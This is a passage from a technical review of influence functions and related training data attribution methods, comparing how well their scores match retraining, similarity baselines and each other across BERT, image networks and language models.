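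The same thing happens in the model that estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the test value is 3, an exact copy of a training value, deleting that training value raises the test loss by 0.39, but deleting the 1 raises it by 1.5. Exact leave-one-out retraining would therefore fail this test.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran such a test on BERT in the same study as the overlap re-test. They used each training example as its own test input and checked whether each method ranked the original first. For sentiment, gradient cosine did so for 95.9 per cent of examples and Euclidean distance between the model's embeddings for 100 per cent. Raw influence did so for 0.01 per cent, about the rate expected from picking at random among the 6,920 training sentences. K and Søgaard's argument can justify some of these misses, but the researchers attributed the failure to high-gradient examples that ranked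 at the top for any input. Checking whether those examples really had the largest effect on so many predictions would require retraining.

Hanawa and colleagues defend their tests as minimal requirements. They cite evidence that people tend to ignore an algorithm after seeing it make errors, and argue that a user who is shown a dog as the reason for a "cat" prediction may dismiss a correct prediction. On this view, passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient for a method to be acceptable. They also acknowledge that the tests cover limited aspects of faithfulness and plausibility.

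This defence is reasonable if the purpose is to show users similar cases, the only use for which they advise against raw influence scores. It doesn't help someone who wants to know which training data caused a prediction. That person should want to see the surprising example if it really was the cause.

K and Søgaard proposed a test with a known cause instead. They added a small trigger to 100 training images of the digit 0, relabelled them as 1, and checked whether these images had the most influence on test images with the same trigger. To reduce differences between training runs, they averaged the scores over 20 models. All the methods they tried picked out the altered digits. When they repeated the experiment on handwritten letters, influence functions failed, while gradient cosine and two versions of TracIn succeeded. (TracIn adds up the effects of a training example over the course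 of training; the usual version sums gradient dot products at saved checkpoints.)

### Embedding similarity as a rival on BERT

Searching the model's embeddings for the nearest training examples may be enough if a user only needs a list of similar examples. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested this on sentiment analysis and NLI.

They first compared how different methods ranked the same training examples. Rankings by influence score were similar to those by gradient dot product, and rankings by relative influence were similar to those by gradient cosine, so the Hessian made little difference to the order.

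The solver may cause some of the agreement between scores with and without the Hessian. The researchers used LiSSA with a large scaling factor, which makes each step's correction for curvature small. If the solver stops early, it returns roughly a multiple of the test gradient, so the scores rank examples in almost the same order as the dot product does.

Next, they took 50 test examples per task, removed the 50 or 500 top-ranked training examples for each, and retrained the model. The table shows the average change in the probability of the originally predicted label, using last-layer scores. A larger drop means the removed examples mattered more.

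| Method | Sentiment, 50 removed | Sentiment, 500 removed | NLI, 50 removed | NLI, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Embedding similarity (Euclidean) | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Influence score | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| Relative influence | −0.071 | −0.537 | −0.068 | −0.347 |
| Gradient dot product | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |
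| Gradient cosine | −0.082 | −0.528 | −0.030 | −0.279 |

For sentiment, removing 500 examples had about the same effect whichever method chose them. For NLI, influence scores beat embedding similarity with 500 removals but were no better than random choice with 50. Gradient cosine, the clear winner of the class tests, did much worse than the plain dot product on NLI with 500 removals, so the examples that look right evidently don't always have the most effect on the model.

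The random baseline is also too easy to beat. It draws from every label, while most of the methods probably favour examples with the predicted label. Removing any 500 of those reduces that label's share of the remaining data. A random choice among examples with the predicted label would have shown how much of the drop came from this reduction.

Scoring one sentiment example with the top five layers took about 5 minutes on a 2015 GPU, compared with less than 0.01 seconds for the last layer and less than 0.0001 seconds for embedding similarity. Scoring all 1,821 test sentences would therefore take about six days with the top five layers and less than 0.2 seconds with embedding similarity. Since the last layer gave nearly the same ranking as the top five, there was little reason to use the slower version. The researchers could not compute influence scores over all of BERT because LiSSA took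 too much computation and became less stable with each layer they included.

### Comparing meaning instead of labels

Two restaurant reviews can share a label but discuss different things. In *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021) therefore replaced the class match with a measure of shared meaning called semantic agreement. They represented a phrase by the difference between the model's embedding of the full text and its embedding of the text with that phrase masked. Semantic agreement is the average cosine similarity between the representation of the key phrase in the test input and those of the key phrases in the retrieved examples.

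Zhang and colleagues compared influence functions with variants of TracIn on two RoBERTa sentiment models. Some variants scored single phrases instead of whole texts. On a set of reviews, the top ten examples from raw influence had a semantic agreement of 14.2 out of 100, and 21.6 per cent of them had the right label. For the best phrase-level variant of TracIn, the figures were 23.9 and 78.0 per cent, respectively. Another phrase-level variant had a semantic agreement of 22.7, although only 8.6 per cent of its examples had the right label. They took this as a sign that label agreement is too simple a measure.

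However, their own measure very likely favours the phrase-level methods. Those methods subtract the gradient of the masked text from that of the full text, or the reverse, and the measure does the same with embeddings. The researchers say that the measure agrees better with human judgement, but their experiments compare methods with one another and not with people's ratings.

The retraining results didn't match either measure. On a second dataset, of comments about neighbourhoods, the researchers removed the half of the training data that each method ranked highest. Accuracy fell by 4.6 points with the TracIn variant that had the best semantic and label agreement, and by 27.8 points with a whole-text variant that had very low semantic agreement. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to randomness in retraining and suggested that retraining may not be a reliable test. The results are just as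 consistent with semantic agreement being a poor indicator of which examples the model needed. If the figures come from one training run per condition, they can't show which explanation is right.

### Influence methods and text search in 2026

For language models, the main alternative to influence scores is BM25, a standard search formula from the 1990s. It ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for document length. Like a comparison of raw inputs, it does not use the model, so it would fail the randomization test.

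Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues measured how far influence and similarity rankings agree in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026). They had six small language models answer 100 prompts, then ranked 100,000 documents for each answer. For OLMo2-1B, influence scores and BM25 shared 11 per cent of their top 100 documents, where unrelated rankings would share 0.1 per cent. Without the Hessian, the overlap was 1 per cent, so the Hessian changed the ranking a great deal here, unlike in the BERT study.

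Of BM25's top 100 documents, 34 per cent were in the top 1,000 by influence, while 28 per cent of the top 100 by influence were in BM25's top 1,000. The researchers suggest using BM25 to find candidates and influence scores to refine the list. This would save a lot of computation, because scoring the documents for one prompt took about an hour on 16 GPUs. But agreement between two rankings can't show which is right, and BM25 may miss influential documents that share few words with the answer.

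Other studies have planted or isolated the cause so that they can check the answer. Yu and colleagues taught a model invented facts and found that BM25 did well throughout, while the standard gradient methods got worse as the number of documents per fact increased. EK-FAC, a close relative of K-FAC, found 70 per cent of the right documents when one document taught each fact and 45 per cent when 50 did. Similarity between the model's final-layer representations, which had rivalled influence scores on BERT, did poorly in every setting. The researchers point out that BM25 had an advantage because each invented function or rule had distinctive words that appeared in both the question and the source. BM25 has done better than gradient methods on some other benchmarks and worse on others. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), for example, reports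 that its gradient-based method beat BM25 and an embedding search at tracing sentences that a model had written.

To identify correct predictions that depended on particular training sentences, Sindlinger and colleagues removed all the sentences they could find that contained a grammatical construction or stated a fact, and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the second model got wrong, then counted how many of the top ten retrieved sentences came from the removed set. To focus on the construction itself, they ranked sentences by how much more they influenced a correct sentence than an incorrect counterpart.

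The best influence method found up to 86 per cent for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30 per cent for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". BM25 scored 100 per cent on reflexives, where the correct and incorrect sentences differ in a single word. It matched the best influence method on one other construction and did worse on the remaining two and on facts. The comparison on facts is a little unfair to BM25, which did substantially better on them when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone.

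Sindlinger and colleagues found that most retrieved sentences from outside the removed set were still indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". A strict test of matching properties would count retrieving such sentences as a failure.

The results for facts were weaker. With the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66 per cent mentioned only one. Of the same sentences, 22 per cent were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the fragments to normalization, which gives a single mention more weight when the text is very short.

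## Does the score predict what happens when examples are removed?

Leave-one-out retraining checks whether deleting an example has the effect its influence score predicts, whereas a class-match test shows only whether the example looks like a reason for the prediction. Researchers usually retrain for a few dozen examples and summarize the agreement as a correlation. A Pearson correlation of 1 means that the predicted and actual changes lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The Spearman correlation compares only the rankings of the changes.

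### The first checks

Koh and Liang first tested the logistic regression that classifies handwritten digits. For one misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest scores in either direction and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes matched closely, as expected for a model that meets the formula's assumptions. An SVM trained to tell 1s from 7s was a slightly harder case because its loss has a kink. The raw formula overestimated the changes considerably, but after Koh and Liang smoothed the kink, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95 for the 100 most influential images.

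Koh and Liang's only test on a deep network used a small convolutional one with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the MNIST digits. The network violated several of the method's assumptions. It had still not converged after 500,000 training steps (another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12), and its Hessian had negative curvature, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

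Two choices made this test easier to pass. After deleting an image, Koh and Liang continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting again from random ones, so the new model was probably still close to the old one. They also retrained only for the highest-scoring images, which can show that those images matter but can't reveal important images with low scores.

### Deleting a thousand examples from BERT's training set

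Han and colleagues tested whether the approximation would hold for BERT, a much larger model. For each test input, they deleted a tenth of the 10,000 training examples at once, retrained, and measured how the model's confidence in its original prediction changed. They repeated this with five random seeds.

| Deleted tenth of the training set | Sentiment, change in points | NLI, change in points |
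|---|---|---|
| Most helpful | −6.00 ± 1.12 | −11.62 ± 2.09 |
| Most harmful | +0.17 ± 0.50 | +2.01 ± 1.44 |
| Scores nearest zero | −1.30 ± 0.54 | +1.01 ± 0.97 |
| Random | −1.67 ± 0.54 | +0.13 ± 1.07 |

Deleting the most helpful examples clearly lowered the predicted probability the most. Part of the fall may come from a change in the balance of labels, since the most helpful examples probably carry the predicted label in most cases. The removal test of Pezeshkpour and colleagues has the same weakness. But a rough calculation suggests that label balance doesn't explain the whole fall. If the two sentiment labels were equally common and all 1,000 deleted examples had the predicted one, the odds of that label would fall by a fifth, which would lower a 90 per cent prediction to about 88. In the NLI data, where about a third of the pairs are entailments, the same reasoning gives a fall of roughly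 four points for an entailment prediction. The measured falls were two to three times as large as these estimates.

The evidence for harmful examples is much weaker. On NLI, deleting them raised confidence by one point more than deleting examples with scores near zero, a difference within the combined uncertainty of the two figures.

Han and colleagues concluded that influence functions behave "reasonably and reliably" for BERT. Their test supports only the weaker claim that the thousand top-ranked examples include many that matter. It can't show whether the first example matters more than the nine-hundredth, and their printed explanations include only the first few.

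### Larger networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) ran the most thorough test of single removals in this period, in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, because it can be fitted by a network small enough to invert the Hessian exactly. This let them separate errors in the influence formula from errors in approximating the inverse. They trained each network to convergence, deleted one flower at a time from the most influential sixth of the training set, and continued training from the existing parameters.

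Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, made the largest difference. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. The penalty adds curvature in every direction, so the Hessian has no nearly flat directions in which the formula would predict a huge parameter change. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, and the researchers had to add damping.

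Widening the network's single hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation was also considerably lower at a depth of eight layers. Replacing the exact inverse with the random estimator that larger models require changed the results only marginally, so most of the error on Iris came from the formula.

They then tested standard image networks ranging from LeNet, with 44,000 parameters, to ResNet-50, with 50 layers. For each network, they chose the test images with the highest and median loss, then deleted the 40 most influential training images for each test image, one at a time. The table gives Pearson correlations. The "no decay" columns use the highest-loss image.

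| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, median loss | Digits, no decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.41 | | | |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
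| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The first row reproduces Koh and Liang's success on the same kind of network. On digits, the correlation drops to 0.24 for ResNet-50. That is hard to distinguish from zero, because 40 unrelated pairs of numbers can easily have a correlation of 0.3 by chance.

On CIFAR-10, the scores did not consistently get worse with network size or better with weight decay. They predicted the effect of removing examples reasonably well for the highest-loss image on all the networks, and did better without weight decay on VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet-18. A correlation of 0.67 from 40 examples is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.81, so the difference for any one network could be luck, but three networks out of five looks more like a pattern. Basu and colleagues suggested that the networks have less spare capacity on CIFAR-10 than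 on digits, and that each architecture may need its own amount of weight decay, but they did not claim to know the reason.

The median-loss columns are probably the most relevant to explanations, since a user is more likely to ask about an ordinary prediction than about the model's worst mistake. The correlation was lower for the median-loss image in nearly every case. On CIFAR-10 it dropped from 0.81 to 0.45 for LeNet and from 0.64 to 0.25 for ResNet-18, which Basu and colleagues called marginal. Even in the small convolutional network, where the scores worked best, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. It also fell sharply when the researchers deleted training images from the 30th percentile of the scores instead of the top.

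### One image in 1.2 million

Basu and colleagues also tested ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters. For each of two test photographs, a kit fox and a Gila monster, they deleted the 50 most influential training images one at a time, continuing training for two more passes through the data after each deletion. The correlation between the influence scores and the measured effects of removal was below 0.15 for both photographs.

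This result is weaker evidence about influence functions than it appears in the figure. Two more passes of training, with nothing deleted, lowered the loss on one of the photographs by 0.679 and raised the loss on the other by 0.066. The fall must have been for the kit fox, because the Gila monster's loss started at only 0.081. Deleting one image from 1.2 million changes the test loss by its influence score divided by 1.2 million, so an image would need a score of about 815,000 to match the 0.679 fall from extra training.

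A shift that was identical in all 50 retrainings would not affect the correlation. But the researchers found that retraining results varied a great deal, enough to hide the tiny effect of deleting a single image, so even a perfect estimator could have had a correlation near zero. They suggested deleting groups of images instead, which would produce an effect large enough to measure.

### Disputes about the test

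Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, blamed the testing procedure. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times with different random starts, which Basu and colleagues had not reported doing, and found no significant effect of depth or width. Unlike the original experiment, however, theirs computed scores for the last layer only and retrained only that layer after deleting an example. Fitting the last layer to fixed features is close to logistic regression regardless of how many layers lie beneath it, so depth was much less likely to make the scores inaccurate.

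The results for larger networks agreed with those of Basu and colleagues. Over ten repetitions on digits and CIFAR-10, the scores correlated significantly with the actual effects of removing examples only for a small fully connected network trained on digits. The scores' accuracy fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

Two of Epifano and colleagues' criticisms are stronger. They showed one case where predicted and actual changes match apart from scale and another where they differ badly. Both have a Spearman correlation of about 0.85, because it compares only the order of the changes, not their size. They also tracked the test loss while retraining after a deletion. It settled smoothly on Iris but jumped on digits, which suggests that the model had left the minimum where the formula applies. They concluded that there was no evidence that influence explanations are inaccurate, but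 if the retraining test is invalid, it can't provide evidence that they are accurate either.

Bae and colleagues accepted that the scores disagree with retraining and asked what they agree with. They split the disagreement into five parts.

| Part | Source of the difference |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining from random parameters ends somewhere else than continuing from the trained ones |
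| Proximity gap | Damping holds the parameters near their trained values |
| Non-convergence gap | Training had not finished, so continuing changes the model whether or not an example is missing |
| Linearization error | The formula extrapolates along a straight line |
| Solver error | The solver only approximates the inverse Hessian |

The model that estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows how the third part misleads. Suppose training stops early, when the estimate is 3 instead of 4. Continuing without the 10 lowers the estimate to 2, a change of −1. Continuing without the 3 raises it to 4.33, a change of +1.33, so the 3 appears to matter more. But continuing with all four values would have raised the estimate to 4 anyway. Compared with 4, deleting the 10 lowers the estimate by 2 and deleting the 3 raises it by only 0.33. Bae and colleagues argue that influence scores are more useful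 than retraining in this respect, because they leave out the effect of extra training.

The five parts were measured on models ranging from logistic regression to a two-layer language model. All five were small for logistic regression. In the neural networks, the first three dominated, and the last two were usually at least ten times smaller. The non-convergence gap was the largest for the language model, whose training was stopped after ten passes through the data.

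They therefore defined a different target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the model that results from starting at the trained parameters and raising the loss on the chosen example while keeping both the parameters and the predictions on the training set close to their original values. For the usual losses, keeping the predictions close amounts to training on the model's own predictions instead of the true labels. This makes the trained model a minimum of that training loss by definition, even if the original training stopped early.

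The next table gives the Pearson correlation between influence estimates and three versions of the ground truth for networks trained on digits. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples per network.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
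| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The first two columns are mostly noise. With 20 examples, any correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 is compatible with no relationship, and randomly chosen examples have smaller effects than the top-ranked ones used in earlier tests. The correlations in the last column are high partly because the influence formula is a linear approximation to the PBRF. They show that the extrapolation and the solver work well, but not that the PBRF is the quantity a user wants.

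Whether the score needs to predict the effect of removing examples depends on its use. Bae and colleagues found that the PBRF can identify mislabelled examples, which doesn't require an exact forecast of retraining. But someone who asks why a model called a photograph a fish, and receives five training images, will naturally assume that the model would have been less confident if trained without them. Under the PBRF interpretation, they are images on which raising the model's loss, while leaving almost everything else unchanged, would make it less confident that the photograph shows a fish. This describes how the trained model responds to small changes, which may have little to do with how it learned to recognize fish.

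Even so, later work adopted the reinterpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) cites four studies that found the scores inaccurate for modern networks, and treats the scores as approximations of the PBRF. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents the reinterpretation as a way around the poor performance of the original form.

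### Deleting groups

Removing a group of examples can have a large enough effect to measure, but it breaks the formula's assumption that the change is small. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested the formula on logistic regression, using five datasets that included the diabetic patients and the dog and fish images from the first case studies. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training examples. They tried to make the formula fail by choosing groups whose removal was likely to change the model substantially, such as examples that share a feature value or that all strongly influence the same test point.

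The sum of the scores in a group ranked the groups almost perfectly by the effect of removing them, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. The predicted sizes of those effects were often badly wrong, and usually too small. These results are also the closest check of the fish explanations, since Koh and Liang had not compared those scores with retraining. They support the explanations for groups of about five images or more, with the network's lower layers frozen.

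The formula underestimates the effect of removal because it uses the Hessian of the full training set, including the removed examples. In the mean example, each of the four values contributes 1 to the total curvature. The 10 has a gradient of −6, so the formula predicts a shift of −6/4 = −1.5. Without the 10, the total curvature is 3, which gives the actual shift of −6/3 = −2. This corrected version, a single Newton step, closely matched the actual effects in the datasets Koh and colleagues tested, though less closely for the diabetic patients. It takes far more computation because each removed group needs its own inverse Hessian.

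They also built counterexamples showing that the strong correlation isn't guaranteed. Why it held in all of their real datasets remained an open question.

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added a term for the way examples in a group interact. For logistic regression on digits, this raised the correlation with retraining by more than 55 per cent when they deleted half of the training set, but it made little difference for small random groups. On a network with two hidden layers, neither version correlated significantly with retraining. In a separate study of fragility, Basu and colleagues found the same for ResNet-18, where the correlations for groups ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 on digits and 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. So the failures on deep networks can't all be the result of deleting too few examples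 to have a measurable effect.

### Scores against retraining in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work uses the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which also relies on deleting groups. Researchers train a model on each of many random subsets of the training data, compute the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual results on a test input, and average over test inputs. If the effects of individual examples simply add up, the correlation across subsets is about the same as the correlation between the scores and the true individual effects. In that case, researchers can also use LDS to assess the scores for single examples without measuring each example's effect separately.

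It takes an enormous amount of training. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained networks on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, 40 times each, which makes 12,000 runs. They used them to measure how far randomness in retraining lowers the correlation. If λ is the variance caused by this randomness divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset, and R is the number of retrainings averaged for each subset, then

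measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

The formula applies to Pearson correlations. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, λ was 3.43, so even a perfect estimator would have a measured correlation of about 0.48 with one retraining per subset and about 0.77 with five. λ was much lower for BERT on a question-answering dataset (0.19) and for the language model GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text (0.39).

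These figures are a reason to doubt the low correlations from the early tests, most of which retrained only once per example. Deleting one image also changes the model far less than deleting half the images. The exact correction doesn't apply to the early tests, because Vary and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks from scratch, while Basu and colleagues continued from the trained parameters, which probably adds less noise.

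Better estimates of the inverse Hessian have improved these predictions. EK-FAC, which *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes as an alternative to the early iterative solvers, still uses the classical influence formula. In experiments on GPT-2 by Vary and colleagues, EK-FAC scores averaged over ten trained models had an LDS of 0.464. That is far better than chance, but the scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings.

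The largest improvement came from replacing the influence function formula with differentiation through the training run itself, as Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) do in *MAGIC*. Each training step computes new parameters from the old ones and a batch of weighted examples. *MAGIC* starts from the test loss and works backwards through the training run, adding up how much each example's weight contributed at each step. This gives the exact rate at which the test loss changes with each example's weight. The method needs no inverse Hessian or damping, and it doesn't assume that training reached a minimum.

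To test whether the score predicts the effect of removing examples, Ilyas and Engstrom deleted random subsets of 1 per cent of the training data and retrained the model with the same initial parameters and order of examples.

| Model | MAGIC | Existing methods |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B, a language model, on instructions | 0.97 | No better than chance |

The predictions of the existing methods, EK-FAC and TRAK, were also wrong by orders of magnitude in absolute terms, while MAGIC predicted the loss itself. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EK-FAC and TRAK, because they estimate how a training procedure responds on average, and Ilyas and Engstrom tested how one particular model responds. Still, both methods scored below 0.4 in every setting and at every subset size tested, including on GPT-2.

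These results help settle a disagreement about why classical influence scores fail for deep networks. The scores treat the effect of deleting data as linear, and they use g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_i to approximate the slope. Basu and colleagues suspected the linear approximation and connected the failures to the high curvature of deep networks. MAGIC also extrapolates linearly, but it is almost exactly right for 1 per cent deletions, so the slope must be the main problem for these models. This agrees with Bae and colleagues' finding that linearization error was small. The linear approximation does eventually fail, and MAGIC's accuracy falls as the deleted share rises towards 20 per cent.

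The method has drawbacks that the classical formula doesn't. Each test prediction needs its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so explaining 50 predictions would take the same computation as 150 to 250 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes ways to estimate the scores for many predictions from a limited number of passes. Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight has a predictable effect, and many standard training recipes don't meet this condition. A workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and count only the examples seen after that, which leaves out the influence of the earliest data. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also finds that whether the scores are valid depends on the training recipe, and cautions that a score describes only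 the run on which it was computed.

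## Do the same examples come back when the model is trained again?

A network's parameters start at random values and its training examples arrive in shuffled order, so two runs on the same data produce two different models. This randomness makes retraining tests noisy, and it may affect the explanations too. For example, two networks trained from different random seeds may both classify a film review as negative, but because of different training examples.

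### The same data from a different random start

K and Søgaard trained small convolutional networks on two easy tasks. One was to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images from MNIST. The other was to tell As from Bs, using about 800 images from CoMNIST, a collection of Cyrillic and Latin letters. The networks classified at least 95 per cent of the test images correctly.

The researchers changed one thing at a time: the initial parameters, the order of the training data, or the batch size (the number of examples in each training step). For each of 200 test images, they scored every training image under two networks and compared the scores. They repeated the comparison for leave-one-out retraining, starting from the same initial parameters after each deletion. The table shows the results when only the initial parameters differed. The last two columns show how much of the highest-scoring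 tenth of training images the two networks had in common, which would be 10 per cent by chance.

| Score | Correlation, digits | Correlation, letters | Top tenth shared, digits | Top tenth shared, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.043 | 0.008 | 19% | 12% |
| Influence score | 0.023 | 0.000 | 26% | 27% |
| TracIn (checkpoints) | 0.782 | 0.791 | 56% | 63% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.782 | 0.617 | 59% | 63% |
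| Gradient cosine | 0.955 | 0.963 | 55% | 35% |

An image's influence score in one network barely predicted its score in the other. Changing the data order or batch size instead gave correlations of at most 0.071 for influence scores and 0.147 for leave-one-out retraining. K and Søgaard inverted the Hessian exactly, so an inaccurate solver can't be the reason, but they found that small changes in the damping altered the scores a lot.

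The first row matters more than the second because, if the measured effect of deleting an image hardly carries over from one run to the next, even a formula that estimated this effect perfectly would give unstable lists. The experiment therefore isn't evidence against influence functions alone. K and Søgaard concluded that leave-one-out retraining is a poor gold standard, since deleting an example changes every training step after its first appearance, and the measured difference includes all of those changes.

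The tasks probably exaggerate the problem. When a training set contains hundreds of nearly identical 1s, deleting any one of them should have a tiny effect that is easily lost in noise.

The overlap for influence scores is also higher than expected from the correlations. About a quarter of the top tenth recurred, well above the tenth expected by chance. Both results could occur if the same images get extreme scores in both networks, but with signs that vary. For example, if the same fifth of the images had all the extreme scores and their signs were random, the correlation would be zero and half of the top tenth would recur.

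### Averaging over many models

K and Søgaard argued that an example's influence depends on the state of the model when it is trained on the example. Later experiments support this. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, trained a network on digits twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of one class. One image had a high influence score in the run where it came first and a much lower score in the run where it came second. Xu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Influence Tracker*, left individual examples out of single passes through the data and measured the change in loss. In a deep network trained on digits, about two thirds of 256 sampled examples had a steady influence throughout training, a tenth mattered mostly early and a fifth mostly late.

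As a remedy, K and Søgaard proposed averaging the scores over many networks trained with different initial parameters and data orders. To test this, they trained two separate sets of 20 networks, averaged the scores within each set, and correlated the two averages.

| Score | Digits, two single networks | Digits, two averages of 20 | Letters, two single networks | Letters, two averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
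| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.238 | 0.595 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Influence score | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.001 | −0.011 |
| TracIn (checkpoints) | 0.811 | 0.939 | 0.710 | 0.944 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.759 | 0.960 | 0.532 | 0.865 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

Averaging helped every method except influence functions, and it helped leave-one-out retraining only on the digits. A simple model shows how much improvement to expect. If each score is a fixed part plus independent noise, and the scores from two networks have a correlation of r, then averages over K networks have a correlation of

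K r / (1 + (K − 1) r)

With r = 0.008 and K = 20, this gives 0.14. Reaching 0.9 would take about 1,100 networks in each set. The true r may be zero, in which case no part of the influence scores on these tasks stays the same across training runs.

Yet the averaged influence scores picked out the altered digits in the researchers' test with planted triggers. The test compared the mean score of 100 altered images with the means of the clean ones, and a group's mean can stay steady when the model is retrained even if the ranking of its members changes. Influence functions may therefore show that a kind of training example mattered even when they can't reliably identify the five examples that mattered most.

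Averaging has since caught on. Vary and colleagues describe it as common practice to compute the scores several times independently and use the mean.

### The same model with a slightly different photograph

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the trained model fixed and changed the test image. They followed the setup of Koh and Liang's fish study, training only the top layer of Inception v3, but used 1,000 photographs of roses and sunflowers. The model reached 97.5 per cent accuracy on held-out images.

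For each of 200 test images, they took the three most influential training images and worked out how each pixel of the test image affected those images' influence scores. They then shifted every pixel by 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, in the direction that lowered the scores. A person can't see the change, and the predicted label stayed the same. On average, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated. In one case the model became more confident in its correct label for a sunflower, but the top training images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses.

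Random changes had much less effect. Shifting each pixel up or down at random by about 10 lowered the rank correlation only to 0.8. The lists are therefore fairly stable under ordinary noise and vulnerable mainly to deliberate attempts to change them.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between targeted and random image changes to the number of inputs. Suppose a model's output is g(w·x), where x is the image, w the weights and g a curved function. Changing the image by δ changes the test gradient roughly in proportion to w·δ. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the d weights are equal in size and w has length 1, each has absolute value 1/√d and the sum is √d, so w·δ is 10ε for 100 pixels and 100ε for 10,000. If each pixel instead moves by ε in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel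 out, and w·δ is typically about ε in size however many pixels there are.

The derivation explains the size of the effect better than it explains the new lists. In this one-layer model, the change multiplies every entry of the test gradient by the same factor, which rescales all the influence scores without reordering them, or reverses their order if the factor is negative. Ghorbani and colleagues show one test image for which the ranking almost completely reversed. But some of the top images can be replaced by others only if the gradient changes direction. In their classifier, the pixel changes must have changed its direction by altering the features that the frozen layers compute.

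### Does instability refute the explanations?

These results suggest an argument against influence explanations:

1. An explanation of a prediction should stay the same if nothing relevant to the prediction changes.
2. Lists of influential examples change with the random seed, or with pixel changes that nobody can see.
3. So the lists don't explain the predictions.

The evidence that the lists of influential examples change comes from tiny tasks and a deliberate attack, but it is strong enough to take seriously. The demand that the lists stay the same is harder to defend, because it assumes that the random seed doesn't matter. A retrained model may predict the same label, but it is a different model. Two doctors may both diagnose pneumonia, one from the X-ray and the other from the sound of the lungs, and accurate accounts of their reasoning would differ. Ghorbani and colleagues make a similar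 point about saliency maps. The maps for two nearly identical images each correctly measure the network's sensitivity, and they differ because the network itself is fragile.

Two training runs can produce different lists of influential examples, and each list can be faithful to its own run. But the lists could also differ because both are wrong, and the difference alone doesn't show which is the case. To defend the lists, someone has to check each one against its own training run, and influence scores for deep networks have mostly matched the results of retraining poorly.

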